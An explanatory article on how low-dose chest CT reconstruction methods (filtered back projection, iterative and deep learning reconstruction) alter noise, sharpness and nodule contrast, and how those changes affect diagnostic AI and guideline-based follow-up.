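# How CT reconstruction affects diagnostic AI on low-dose chest scans

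## How a low-dose chest scan becomes an image, and what diagnostic AI does with it

Computed tomography (CT) computes cross-sectional images of the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Lung cancer screening programmes offer low-dose CT (LDCT) of the chest to people with a long history of smoking. The scan takes one breath-hold, needs no contrast agent and delivers roughly 1 to 2 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation, a fraction of the dose of an ordinary chest CT. The low dose makes the measurements noisy. The scanner's software removes part of that noise during reconstruction, the step that turns measurements into images. In many hospitals, a diagnostic algorithm then analyses the images for lung nodules, small rounded spots, a few of which turn out to be early cancers.

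One scan can yield several different images. The screening protocol at Gundersen, a US hospital group, produces seven image series from each scan, with slices from 1 to 8 mm thick, some smooth and some sharp. One series, with 1 mm slices and a fairly sharp filter, is labeled "Lung CAD", for computer-aided detection. Whoever writes such a protocol has to decide which image the algorithm should receive, and the best image for finding a nodule may not be the best for measuring it.

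### From X-ray counts to an image

An X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much radiation gets through along many lines. If N₀ photons are emitted along a line and N reach the detector, then N = N₀ × e^(−p), where p is the total attenuation along that line. The scanner calculates p = ln(N₀/N) for every line at every angle, and these totals are the raw data. Reconstruction uses them to calculate the attenuation at each point and stores one value for each voxel, the small box of tissue that a pixel represents.

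CT expresses that value in Hounsfield units (HU), defined as 1000 × (μ − μ_water)/μ_water, where μ is the attenuation of the tissue. Water is therefore 0 HU and air is −1000 HU. Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) scanned an artificial chest, or phantom, for *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*. Its lung tissue was about −900 HU, its solid nodules were 100 HU, and its ground-glass nodules, which imitate hazy lesions, were −630 HU. The solid nodules therefore differed from the lung by about 1,000 HU, and the ground-glass nodules by only about 270 HU. Noise of 100 HU would hardly obscure the solid nodules, but it is more than a third of the contrast between the ground-glass nodules and the lung.

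CT scanners use three types of reconstruction. Filtered back projection (FBP) applies a direct formula, iterative reconstruction (IR) corrects the image repeatedly, and deep learning reconstruction (DLR) uses a trained neural network to suppress noise. AI can therefore be used twice, first to make the image and then to interpret it. *Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, a review by Cellina, Cacioppa and colleagues (2023), describes both uses. The two networks usually come from different companies, which trained them on different images.

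The reconstruction kernel and the slice thickness also affect the image. The kernel is a filter, and a sharp one keeps edges and fine detail along with the noise, while a soft one blurs both. Slice thickness is the depth of tissue that the software averages into each image. In *Lung Cancer Screening*, the Canadian Association of Radiologists specifies both a sharp and a soft series for every screening scan, with slices of 1.25 mm or less where possible and never above 2.5 mm.

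### Why less radiation means more noise

Photons arrive at random. If a detector receives N of them on average, the count varies between measurements with a standard deviation of √N, so the relative noise is √N/N, or 1/√N. This is 1% for 10,000 photons and about 3.2% for 1,000. The number of photons is proportional to the dose, so a tenth of the dose gives about 3.2 (√10) times the relative noise before any noise reduction.

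Two quantities describe the dose. CTDIvol, in milligray (mGy), is the standard measure of a scanner's radiation output, calibrated on a plastic cylinder rather than the patient. Effective dose, in millisieverts (mSv), estimates the risk to the whole body by weighting each organ for its sensitivity to radiation. Physicists convert CTDIvol to effective dose by multiplying it by the scan length in centimetres and, for an adult chest, by about 0.014. A 30 cm scan at 3 mGy gives about 1.3 mSv.

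Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a reference level of 13 mGy for a standard chest CT. They put screening scans at 1.5 to 2.0 mSv, a quarter to a fifth of the conventional dose, and ultra-low-dose CT (ULDCT) at 0.13 to 0.44 mSv. Screening protocols vary considerably. AAPM, the American association of medical physicists, sets a ceiling of 3.0 mGy for a standard-sized patient. Germany allows 1.3 mGy, with exceptions for large patients, according to the medical association Landesärztekammer Hessen (2026). The European Society of Thoracic Imaging recommends aiming for an average below 1 mSv, with a CTDIvol of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 mGy depending on body weight (Revel, Biederer and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*). Revel, Biederer and colleagues add that no one has validated ultra-low-dose protocols prospectively for screening.

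*Optimal slice thickness for object detection with longitudinal partial volume effects* (Monnin, Sfameni and colleagues, 2016) measured noise in images of a phantom scanned at several doses and reconstructed with FBP at three slice thicknesses. Noise fell as the product of dose and thickness to the power 0.505, almost exactly the square-root rule. For one model-based IR method, which fits a detailed model of the scanner to the raw data, the exponent was 0.229, so cutting the dose to a tenth raises the noise only 1.7 times. However, the FBP measurements ran from 11.8 to 106.5 mGy, far above any screening dose. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2025) describes how, when very few photons reach the detector, the electronics add noise and the starved measurements leave streaks and rings in the image. The square-root rule therefore probably underestimates the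 noise at the bottom of the ultra-low range.

CTDIvol alone does not determine image noise. *Lung cancer screening CT acquisition protocols for three generations of CT systems* compared scanners under the German rules and found that a medium-sized phantom needed 1.30 mGy on the oldest model and about 0.96 mGy on its successor to reach the same contrast-to-noise ratio.

Thicker slices reduce noise, but they also reduce the contrast of small nodules. Noise depends on dose times thickness, so going from 1 mm to 5 mm slices cuts it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But a small nodule fills only part of a thick slice, and averaging it with the surrounding lung dilutes its contrast. Monnin and colleagues calculated that an object keeps a fraction λ(1 − λ/4) of its contrast, where λ is the object's length divided by the slice thickness, for λ up to 2. For a sphere, the length is π/4 times the diameter,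 so a 4 mm nodule in 5 mm slices has a λ of 0.63 and keeps 53% of its contrast. Since the noise has slightly more than halved and the contrast has nearly halved, the nodule is barely easier to see, and blurring along the body's axis makes its edges harder to locate. Revel and colleagues recommend slices of 1 mm or less.

### The four jobs, and how to score them

Diagnostic AI does four things with nodules on these scans, and each produces a different kind of output.

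A detection algorithm (CAD) marks suspected nodules. Measurement software draws a boundary around a nodule and calculates its diameter or volume from the voxels inside, so the result depends on where the nodule's edge appears in the image. Classification software labels a nodule as solid or subsolid. Subsolid nodules include ground-glass nodules and part-solid ones, which have a dense core. Risk software estimates the probability of cancer for either a single nodule or the person. The October 2026 review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* treats these two kinds of risk estimate as separate tasks, because predicting a future cancer draws on the entire scan and may not involve a visible nodule.

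Commercial products often combine several jobs. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software*, reported that the US regulator cleared a package in November that characterises and measures nodules, and a companion that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. When a hospital sends one image series to such a suite, its choice of series applies to every job.

Four measures recur in the evidence:

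- Sensitivity is the share of true nodules, or of people with cancer, that the algorithm flags.
- Specificity is the share of people or scans without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- False positives per scan is the average number of marks it places on things that are not nodules.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

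Sensitivity is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In the studies collected in *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), detection models had higher sensitivity than radiologists (86–98% against 68–76%) but lower specificity (78–87% against 87–92%). Detection rates also depend on which nodules are counted. Tsuchiya and colleagues calculated each rate twice, once over all 96 chances to find a nodule and once over the 84 that involved nodules large enough to meet the detector's specification.

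AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores. If a new reconstruction raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but more people would cross a fixed cut-off and go on to further tests. Readers cannot rule this out when a study reports only AUC.

### How a small change in a number changes the follow-up

The algorithm's output matters because guidelines attach fixed consequences to it. US screening uses Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's set of categories, as set out in *Lung RADS 2022* (2022). For nodules found on scans done for other reasons, many radiologists use the rules of the Fleischner Society (2017), an international society for chest imaging. These rules expressly exclude screening. The editorial *Pulmonary nodule management* (2026) confirms that both guidelines are still used for the first sorting of patients. For a single solid nodule on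 a first scan, the two guidelines work as follows.

| Diameter | Lung-RADS category and next step | Fleischner, low-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | 2: screening scan in 12 months | No routine follow-up |
| 6 to 8 mm | 3: LDCT in 6 months | CT at 6–12 months |
| 8 to 15 mm | 4A: LDCT in 3 months, perhaps PET/CT | Consider CT, PET/CT or tissue sampling at 3 months |
| 15 mm or more | 4B: referral for further evaluation | As above |

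A nodule of exactly 8 mm belongs to the higher group in Lung-RADS and to the lower one under Fleischner.

If a nodule measured 5.8 mm in one reconstruction and 6.1 mm in another, Lung-RADS would call for the next scan after twelve months based on the first measurement and after six based on the second. The 0.3 mm difference is less than half a pixel in a 512 by 512 pixel image that covers 35 cm. Rounding does not remove it, because Lung-RADS takes the mean of the long and short axes to one decimal place. Versions before 1.1 used whole millimetres, according to GO2 for Lung Cancer's *Latest Update to Lung-RADS 1.1 Is Complete*. The Fleischner rules still round to the nearest millimetre, but small differences can change follow-up there too, since a change from 5.4 to 5.5 mm takes a nodule from no follow-up to a repeat CT.

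Such differences are larger in volume, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter. A 5% difference in diameter, from 5.8 to 6.1 mm, is a 16% difference in volume, from 102 to 119 mm³. The lower limit in Lung-RADS is 113 mm³, the volume of a 6 mm sphere, so the nodule changes category by volume too.

European practice assesses nodules by volume and growth. According to Revel and colleagues, a solid nodule under 100 mm³ is a negative result, one of 100 to 250 mm³ needs another scan at six months, one of 250 to 500 mm³ needs another at three months, and anything larger needs a diagnostic work-up. At the repeat scan, the decision depends on the volume doubling time, t × ln 2 / ln(V₂/V₁), where t is the interval between scans and V₁ and V₂ are the first and second volumes. In the 100 to 250 mm³ group, a doubling time below 400 days sends the patient to a specialist team. A doubling time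 of 400 days corresponds to growth of about 37% in volume, or about 11% in diameter, over six months. If the second scan uses a reconstruction that makes nodules look larger, part of the measured growth is an artefact, so the European recommendations call for constant acquisition and reconstruction settings throughout follow-up.

Nodule type can matter more than size. Under Lung-RADS, a 10 mm solid nodule on a first scan is category 4A, with a follow-up scan in three months. A part-solid nodule of the same size with a 5 mm solid core is category 3, with a follow-up scan in six months. A 10 mm pure ground-glass nodule is category 2, with the next scan in a year. A reconstruction that blurs away a small dense core, or makes a hazy nodule look denser, could therefore shift the follow-up by months without changing the nodule's diameter.

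### The choices, in order

Five decisions determine what the AI receives: the dose, the reconstruction method, the kernel, the slice thickness, and which image series is sent to it. Only the dose cannot be changed after the scan. A technologist can repeat the reconstruction with other settings as long as the raw data exist, but scanners usually delete the raw data within days or weeks, leaving only the finished images.

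The reconstruction method often depends on the scanner's manufacturer. The screening protocol of OHSU (2025), a university hospital in Oregon, covers scanners from four manufacturers and prescribes a different iterative reconstruction product for each: ADMIRE at strength 3 on Siemens, iDose at level 2 on Philips, AIDR 3D on Canon and ASIR at 40% on GE. An algorithm used across the whole hospital would receive images reconstructed in all four ways.

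Rules rarely specify which image series diagnostic AI should analyse. Germany's screening ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Zulässigkeit der Anwendung der Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie zur Früherkennung von Lungenkrebs* (reproduced by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2024), requires a sharp kernel for the lung and a smooth one for the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. It also requires model-based IR or a method that saves at least as much dose, and software that detects nodules and measures their volume. It does not specify which series that software should analyse.

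The manufacturer of the detector that Tsuchiya and colleagues tested requires non-contrast scans of adults, reconstructed with a lung kernel and slices under 5 mm, but does not list a required reconstruction method. The researchers computed four images from each set of raw data, one each with FBP, hybrid IR (a blend of FBP and iterative correction), model-based IR and DLR. All four were valid input under the manufacturer's requirements.

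## How each reconstruction method removes noise and what it changes in the image

For each scan, Tsuchiya and colleagues computed four images from the same photons. The images differed because each reconstruction method separates noise from anatomy in its own way. FBP hardly separates them. Iterative methods apply a rule about anatomy, usually that neighbouring voxels have similar values except at an edge. DLR relies on examples of good images.

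### Filtered back projection

At each angle, the scanner records a profile, which is the row of attenuation totals across the detector. Back projection smears each profile across the image along the paths of its X-rays and adds up the results from all angles. This puts every structure in the right place but blurs it, because the profiles together cover coarse detail more densely than fine detail. Spatial frequency measures how fine a detail is. For example, alternating bright and dark stripes, each 1 mm wide, have a frequency of 0.5 cycles per millimetre. The density of coverage at frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so FBP multiplies the component of each profile at frequency f by f before back projection. This multiplier is called the ramp filter because its graph is a straight line rising from zero.

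The ramp filter restores sharpness but also amplifies noise. Photon noise in a profile is about equally strong at all frequencies, and the ramp amplifies it most at the highest ones. Noise power in the finished image is proportional to frequency, so it is ten times as high at 0.5 cycles per millimetre as at 0.05. This noise looks like fine grain.

The reconstruction kernel multiplies the ramp by a factor, W(f). The image shows W(f) times the true contrast at each frequency, and the noise power becomes proportional to f × W(f)². With a soft kernel, W falls towards zero at moderate frequencies, which removes most of the grain along with the finest vessels. With a sharp kernel, W stays near 1 up to higher frequencies. Some lung kernels raise W above 1, which exaggerates edges. In *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, Viry, Monnin and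 colleagues (2026) found that the "Lung" kernel of a GE scanner amplified some detail to as much as 1.8 times its true contrast.

FBP is close to linear. A nodule with twice the contrast in the patient has twice the contrast in the image, and the kernel blurs a faint nodule as much as a bright one. Physicists use FBP as the reference for comparing the other methods because it is predictable in this way.

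### Iterative reconstruction

Hybrid IR starts from FBP. Manufacturers do not publish every detail, but the general procedure is no secret. The software first smooths the raw measurements that rest on very few photons, and computes an image. It then compares each voxel with its neighbours and pulls it towards them if the difference is small enough to be noise. After several rounds, it blends the result with the FBP image:

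final image = (1 − s) × FBP image + s × iterated image

The user sets the strength, s. On GE scanners it is a percentage, so the 40% ASIR setting in OHSU's protocol mixes 40% of the iterated image with 60% of the FBP image. Philips and Siemens use numbered levels, which need not correspond to a simple percentage. Radiologists rarely choose full strength because the image starts to look artificial. *The Value of Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes the look as waxy and plastic-like.

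Model-based IR (MBIR) treats reconstruction as an optimisation problem. *Learning a stable approximation of an existing but unknown inverse mapping* contrasts it with direct formulas such as FBP, which typically do not address noise explicitly. An optimisation can include a description of the noise and of other physical effects. In its usual form, MBIR searches for the image x that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ (pᵢ − [Ax]ᵢ)² + β Σⱼₖ φ(xⱼ − xₖ)

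The first sum is the misfit to the raw data. Here pᵢ is the total attenuation the scanner measured along line i, and [Ax]ᵢ is the total it would have measured if the patient matched x exactly. The matrix A models the scanner and can include the true width of the X-ray source and detector elements, which FBP treats as points. The weight wᵢ is proportional to N, the number of photons that arrived along line i, because the variance of pᵢ is about 1/N. A line through the shoulders that delivers 1,000 photons therefore counts a tenth as much as a line through the lungs that delivers 10,000, which suppresses streaks.

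The second sum penalises roughness over all pairs of neighbouring voxels, j and k, and φ grows with the difference between them. If φ were the square of the difference, minimising the total would blur edges, so designers often make φ quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it. If the threshold is 50 HU, the smoothing force per HU of difference is a twentieth as strong at the 1,000 HU edge of a solid nodule as it is for a small noise fluctuation. It is about a fifth as strong at the 270 HU edge of a ground-glass nodule, and a 40 HU step is smoothed as strongly as noise.

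The constant β sets the balance between the two sums. The formula implies that sharpness depends on contrast, because the penalty smooths faint edges more than strong ones. It also implies that sharpness depends on dose, because fewer photons lower every weight wᵢ, which gives the penalty more influence unless the software reduces β to match. At lower doses the penalty probably removed more of the noise, along with some detail, which would explain why MBIR noise rose so slowly as the dose fell in the measurements of Monnin and colleagues.

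To find the minimum, the software starts from a rough image, calculates the projections it would produce, compares them with the measured ones and corrects the image. It repeats this cycle until the corrections become negligible. Each round takes about as much computing as several FBP reconstructions, which is one reason hybrid IR became more common than full MBIR.

### Deep learning reconstruction and image-domain denoising

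DLR replaces the handwritten rule about roughness with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. Jiang and colleagues describe how GE trained its version, TrueFidelity. Engineers fed the raw data of a low-dose scan into the network and compared the output with an FBP image from a high-dose scan. They used the difference to adjust the network, repeated the process until the output stabilised, and then tested the network on new cases. The simplest form of such training minimises the average squared difference between output and target over the examples.

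A network's training target determines what its output looks like. *Impact of an artificial intelligence deep‐learning reconstruction algorithm for CT* (Greffier, Si‐Mohamed and colleagues, 2022) lists the targets of three products. GE used high-quality FBP images of phantoms and patients. Canon trained AiCE on high-quality MBIR images of patients, and Philips trained Precise Image to reproduce FBP images at routine dose. Philips made its low-dose examples by adding simulated photon and electronic noise to routine scans, so input and target showed the same patient in the same position without a second scan. A network trained on FBP images should keep some of their fine grain, while one trained on MBIR images can pick up their smoothness.

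The network can clean the raw data, the image, or both. *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* reports that AIIR, from the manufacturer United Imaging, puts a neural denoiser inside the MBIR loop. The software therefore repeatedly compares the denoised image with the measurements. A network that maps projections to an image in a single pass does not make this comparison.

In image-domain denoising, separate software removes noise from the finished images after reconstruction. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-domain deep learning denoising for low-dose chest CT*, applied one such product, AiR Denoising, to images from a Siemens scanner that had no DLR. The software needs only the stored images, so it works with old scanners and with scans whose raw data no longer exist. But it has no photon counts to show which parts of an image are least reliable, and it cannot recover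 detail that the kernel or an earlier iterative step has removed. The developer did not fully disclose the network's design or training data to the investigators, so a hospital cannot easily check whether the training data included images made with its own kernel.

The table gives the type of each main commercial system. Authors differ on whether to class ASIR-V and ADMIRE as hybrid IR or MBIR, because both include some modelling of the scanner. *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* (Schuppert, Rahn and colleagues, 2025) uses the Philips system IMR as its iterative comparison. *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* (Meier, Somasundaram and Brady, 2026) lists most of the DLR and image-domain products.

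| Type | Systems |
|---|---|
| Hybrid IR | ASIR and ASIR-V (GE), iDose4 (Philips), AIDR 3D (Canon), SAFIRE and ADMIRE (Siemens) |
| MBIR | IMR (Philips), Veo (GE), FIRST (Canon) |
| DLR | TrueFidelity (GE), AiCE (Canon), Precise Image (Philips), AIIR (United Imaging) |
| DLR that also increases resolution | PIQE (Canon) |
| Image-domain denoising | ClariCT.AI (ClariPi), PixelShine (AlgoMedica), AiR Denoising (Sinovision) |

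### How physicists measure texture and sharpness

The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation of HU values in a uniform region, which does not distinguish fine grain from coarse blotches. Fine grain of 50 HU largely averages out over a 5 mm nodule, but equally strong blotches several millimetres wide do not, and some resemble nodules.

The noise power spectrum (NPS) describes this noise texture by showing how much noise there is at each spatial frequency. To measure it, physicists scan a uniform phantom, subtract the mean from a block of voxels, and take the Fourier transform, which splits the remaining fluctuations into frequencies. The NPS is the squared magnitude of the transform, averaged over many blocks and scaled by the voxel volume divided by the number of voxels. The area under the NPS equals the noise variance, so the square root of that area is the standard deviation.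 The average frequency of the NPS, ∫ f × NPS(f) df / ∫ NPS(f) df, summarizes the texture in one number, with lower values meaning coarser noise.

The task transfer function (TTF) measures sharpness as the share of an object's contrast that the image keeps at each spatial frequency, relative to the share kept at frequency zero. To measure it, physicists scan a cylinder, plot the HU values across its edge, take the slope of that curve and apply a Fourier transform. A common summary is TTF50%, the frequency at which the TTF drops to half. One cylinder is enough for FBP, but the newer methods require one whose contrast resembles the lesion's, scanned at the dose in question, because their sharpness depends on both contrast and dose. *Hybrid phantom for lung CT* adds that these methods also do not follow the usual relation between noise and dose, which makes traditional image-quality measures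 inadequate.

### What the phantom measurements show

Viry and colleagues measured both functions on a GE scanner with the Lung kernel. The table below gives their results at 0.8 mGy, one of the three output levels that the European Society of Thoracic Imaging recommends for screening. ASIR-V at 0% is equivalent to FBP. The last column gives the frequency at which the kernel amplifies detail most, and a lower value means a less sharp image.

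| Reconstruction | Noise relative to FBP | Average noise frequency (per mm) | Peak of the TTF (per mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIR-V 0% (FBP) | 1.00 | 0.474 | 0.286 |
| ASIR-V 80% | 0.42 | 0.382 | 0.225 |
| TrueFidelity Low | 0.60 | 0.455 | 0.301 |
| TrueFidelity Medium | 0.47 | 0.441 | 0.326 |
| TrueFidelity High | 0.35 | 0.423 | 0.316 |

ASIR-V at 80% and TrueFidelity at medium strength removed similar amounts of noise, so they are the fairest settings to compare. ASIR-V lowered the average noise frequency by 19% and TrueFidelity by 7%. ASIR-V also reduced sharpness, while TrueFidelity slightly increased it. DLR still made the noise texture somewhat coarser, and more so at higher strengths.

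How blotchy IR images look also depends on the product and the kernel. Greffier and colleagues scanned phantoms on a Philips scanner at five doses from 0.4 to 9.5 mGy. At its highest level, iDose4 roughly halved the noise with both a soft-tissue and a lung kernel. It lowered the average noise frequency by 23% with the soft-tissue kernel but by less than 2% with the lung kernel. Lower-frequency noise looks blotchier, so IR does not always make lung images blotchy on this scanner.

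The same experiment confirmed that the sharpness of IR images depends on contrast. Greffier and colleagues used one insert that differed from its surroundings by about 95 HU and an air-filled one that differed by about 1,000 HU. As they raised the iDose4 level, the edge of the faint insert became less sharp and the edge of the air insert became sharper, roughly as the penalty in the MBIR formula would predict. Edges were also less sharp at lower doses. Precise Image gave sharper edges than FBP or iDose4 on both inserts at most doses. But at 0.4 mGy with the lung kernel, its two smoothest settings lost that advantage on the faint insert.

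DLR does not always reduce noise either. Precise Image has five settings, and with the lung kernel the two sharpest produced 11% and 39% more noise than FBP. The smoothest produced 29% less noise than the highest level of iDose4, but two chest radiologists rated its lung images too smooth for clinical use at 2.5 mGy and above. They found the smoothing acceptable at 0.4 mGy. A setting chosen on ordinary chest scans may therefore be wrong for an ultra-low-dose protocol.

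DLR products differ from one another even more than these settings do. Meier and colleagues compared PIQE with TrueFidelity at twelve doses between about 0.7 and 20 mGy. PIQE doubles the number of pixels along each side of the image, from 512 to 1,024, and is designed to approach the detail of a scanner with smaller detector elements. At about 16 mGy, its TTF50% for a bone-like insert ranged from 21% below FBP to 84% above it, depending on the kernel, and was 18–21% below FBP with the lung kernel. TrueFidelity raised the value by 4–15%. As the dose fell, PIQE lost sharpness and its noise became coarser, while TrueFidelity changed little. At doses below about 5 mGy, which include every screening dose, PIQE's fine-detail resolution dropped substantially for low-contrast inserts with the body kernel.

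Meier and colleagues used 5 mm slices, much thicker than those used for screening, and made no formal statistical comparison. GE and Canon both fund two of the three authors, so the product ranking does not obviously favour a sponsor. The result matters mainly because PIQE looked excellent at ordinary doses, so a buyer who tested it only at those doses would have missed the change.

In patients, the noise reduction varies with the tissue. Jiang and colleagues reconstructed the raw data of 48 low-dose chest scans, at about 2 mGy, with ASIR-V at 50% and with TrueFidelity. The high setting of TrueFidelity reduced the standard deviation of pixel values by 55% in the aorta but by only 12% in the lung, where two radiologists saw no improvement. Part of the variation in a patch of lung comes from small vessels and airways rather than noise, and a good method should preserve it. A brochure figure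 for noise reduction in soft tissue is therefore a poor guide to the lung images that a nodule detector receives.

### Erased and invented structures

A learned method can remove a faint structure even when it works as trained. Suppose the noisy data at some spot fit two images equally well, one with a nodule 100 HU above its surroundings and one without, and that a nodule was present in one in five of the training examples with such data. The output with the smallest average squared error is the weighted average of the two images, which shows a smudge of 20 HU, so the nodule loses 80% of its contrast. With more photons, the data would fit one image clearly better and the loss would shrink.

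Viry and colleagues observed this pattern in TrueFidelity, a commercial product. They placed small calcium cylinders in a chest phantom and scanned it at six doses from 0.2 to 7 mGy. At 0.2 mGy, TrueFidelity's high setting cut the contrast of the faintest 3 mm cylinder by 82% and that of the densest 5 mm cylinder by 10%. At 7 mGy, the loss was at most 5%. ASIR-V preserved contrast better at every dose. They also calculated a detectability index, which uses contrast, sharpness and noise to predict how easily a person would spot each cylinder. At 0.8 mGy, the index for the faintest 3 mm cylinder was 42% lower with TrueFidelity's high setting than with ASIR-V at 80%, although the TrueFidelity image had less noise and sharper edges. At 3 and 7 mGy, TrueFidelity's high setting gave the highest index for every cylinder.

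The TTF did not reveal the loss because it equals 1 at frequency zero by definition, so a uniform drop in a lesion's contrast cancels out. The researchers also measured it on a plastic rod 70 mm across, which is far too large for the network to remove as noise. This weakens the evidence for some of the dose reductions that phantom studies attribute to DLR. Greffier and colleagues calculated that, with the smoothest setting of Precise Image, a 5 mm ground-glass lesion would be as detectable at 1.67 mGy as at 10 mGy with iDose4, a dose reduction of 83%. They used the measured noise and sharpness but assumed a lesion contrast of 200 HU at every dose. If Precise Image behaves like TrueFidelity at low dose, the true reduction is smaller. However, Viry and colleagues used cylinders of calcium in soft-tissue material, and the contrast loss may be larger or smaller for a ground-glass nodule in lung.

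Invented detail has a related cause. When the measurements fit several possible images, the network fills the gap with whatever was common in its training data. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* explains that this can add or remove realistic-looking detail, and that the risk rises as the scanner takes fewer measurements. Researchers call both errors hallucinations. The errors also depend on how the network is trained. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network is trained to distinguish the output from real images, and the first is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real. A 20 HU smudge looks unreal, so this training favours either a crisp nodule or clean lung, and the network will sometimes produce the wrong one.

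Much of the early alarm was about scans with missing measurements. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that such data do not determine the image uniquely, even without noise. A low-dose chest scan still measures every line at every angle, but with fewer photons. Its ambiguity comes from noise and mainly affects small, faint structures.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) tested six research networks, four for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and two for CT, that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. The researchers used an algorithm to search for the tiny change to the input that would alter the output most. In several networks, almost invisible changes produced severe artefacts, some of which looked like anatomy. The researchers also added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to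 test whether small details would survive. One CT network, trained only on images of ellipses, erased the symbols and letters completely. An MRI network that was highly sensitive to tiny changes reproduced them well, so passing one test did not predict passing the other. Both CT networks also performed worse when they received more measurements than in training.

Antun and colleagues ran conventional methods on the same data and found them stable. But according to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues later found that a conventional method was sensitive to the same kinds of disturbance, and that the networks were more robust. Antun and colleagues also acknowledged that harmful artefacts might be infrequent in practice.

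Newer networks still have this weakness. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes to the input can make current MRI networks that include a model of the scanner produce false structures. It also concludes that ordinary noise could easily do the same. The experiment does not establish this, because an algorithm searched for the harmful changes, and random noise will seldom match them.

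In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration counted errors in CT images whose resolution they had reduced fourfold and then restored with a GAN. They divided each restored image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and compared each patch with the original, frequency by frequency. They flagged a patch as a likely hallucination if it stopped matching the original at too low a frequency. In one example, the restored image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one.

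The GAN was trained on smooth-kernel images. Kc and colleagues flagged 3.7% of patches when the test images also had a smooth kernel and 6.5% when they had a sharp one. The mismatch between training and test images may not explain the whole difference. A second network, trained on sharp-kernel images, also did worse on sharp images than on smooth ones (7.5% against 4.2%), which suggests that fine detail is harder to restore. These rates do not apply to chest screening, because the test set came from a single patient, scanned from the upper abdomen to the lower leg, and a fourfold loss of resolution destroys far more information than a low dose does.

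For commercial chest CT, there is much less evidence that DLR invents structures than that it reduces contrast. The September 2026 review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists both as risks of DLR, particularly at ultra-low dose and strong settings. Meier and colleagues cite an evaluation of PIQE in an inflated pig lung, in which readers rated small airways and the fine walls between lobules favourably at all doses but noticed "fine wrinkle-like artifacts within the lobules" at lower doses. Meier and colleagues saw similar textures in their own low-dose patient images. Neither observation shows that the software can invent a nodule, but fine lines are among the features radiologists look for in early lung scarring.

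Several patient studies found little or no distortion. Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference in mean HU between ASIR-V and TrueFidelity in any of five tissues. *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality* (Greffier, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) measured the largest lung tumour in each of 30 patients and found no significant change in its length between iDose4 and three settings of Precise Image. But the average output was 6.3 mGy and 27 of the tumours were at least 1 cm long, and the phantom results would also predict almost no effect at that dose and size.

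*Image-Domain GAN Denoising for Sn100 kVp Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT* (Yao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to those of screening. The researchers applied AiR Denoising, which uses a GAN, to two scans of each of 262 people, with median outputs of 1.28 and 0.68 mGy. At both doses it reduced noise and changed the mean HU of each tissue by less than 1 HU. The researchers, one of whom works for the developer, measured these values in areas of about 100 mm² that avoided lesions. Radiology reports had recorded nodules in 241 of the 262 people, with a median size of 4 mm, but the study did not test whether the nodules kept their contrast. Yao and colleagues therefore do not claim that the denoised scans are equivalent for diagnosis or screening. For low-dose scans meant to detect small or faint lesions, Viry and colleagues advise using DLR at low or medium strength, or IR, instead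 of the strongest DLR setting.

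## Why a cleaner image may or may not help an algorithm

A reconstruction with less noise usually looks better to a person, but it may or may not help a detection algorithm. Processing a finished image cannot add information about the patient, so an ideal algorithm would gain nothing from it. Real algorithms are not ideal, and can perform better when other software reduces the noise first. However, an algorithm with fixed weights, like most products in clinical use, can perform worse when its input changes, even if the new images look better. Together, these points explain why studies of denoising reach such different results.

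### What processing cannot add

Let Y be the truth about a patient (nodule or no nodule), X the image, and Z a denoised version computed from X alone. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processed data is computed from the original data, so it cannot contain any information about the patient that the original lacks. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that the best possible classifier of processed data has an error rate at least as high as that of the best possible classifier of the original data. Reversible processing, such as doubling every voxel value, loses no information, but setting all fine detail to zero is irreversible and removes whatever that detail showed about the patient.

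A denoising network does add knowledge of what anatomy usually looks like, learned from other patients, but the ideal classifier already has that knowledge. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) builds a detector from a denoising network trained only on images without a lesion. The network's output helps estimate how probable the noisy image is with and without a lesion. In a simulated task, this detector came close to ideal performance and clearly beat the best linear detector.

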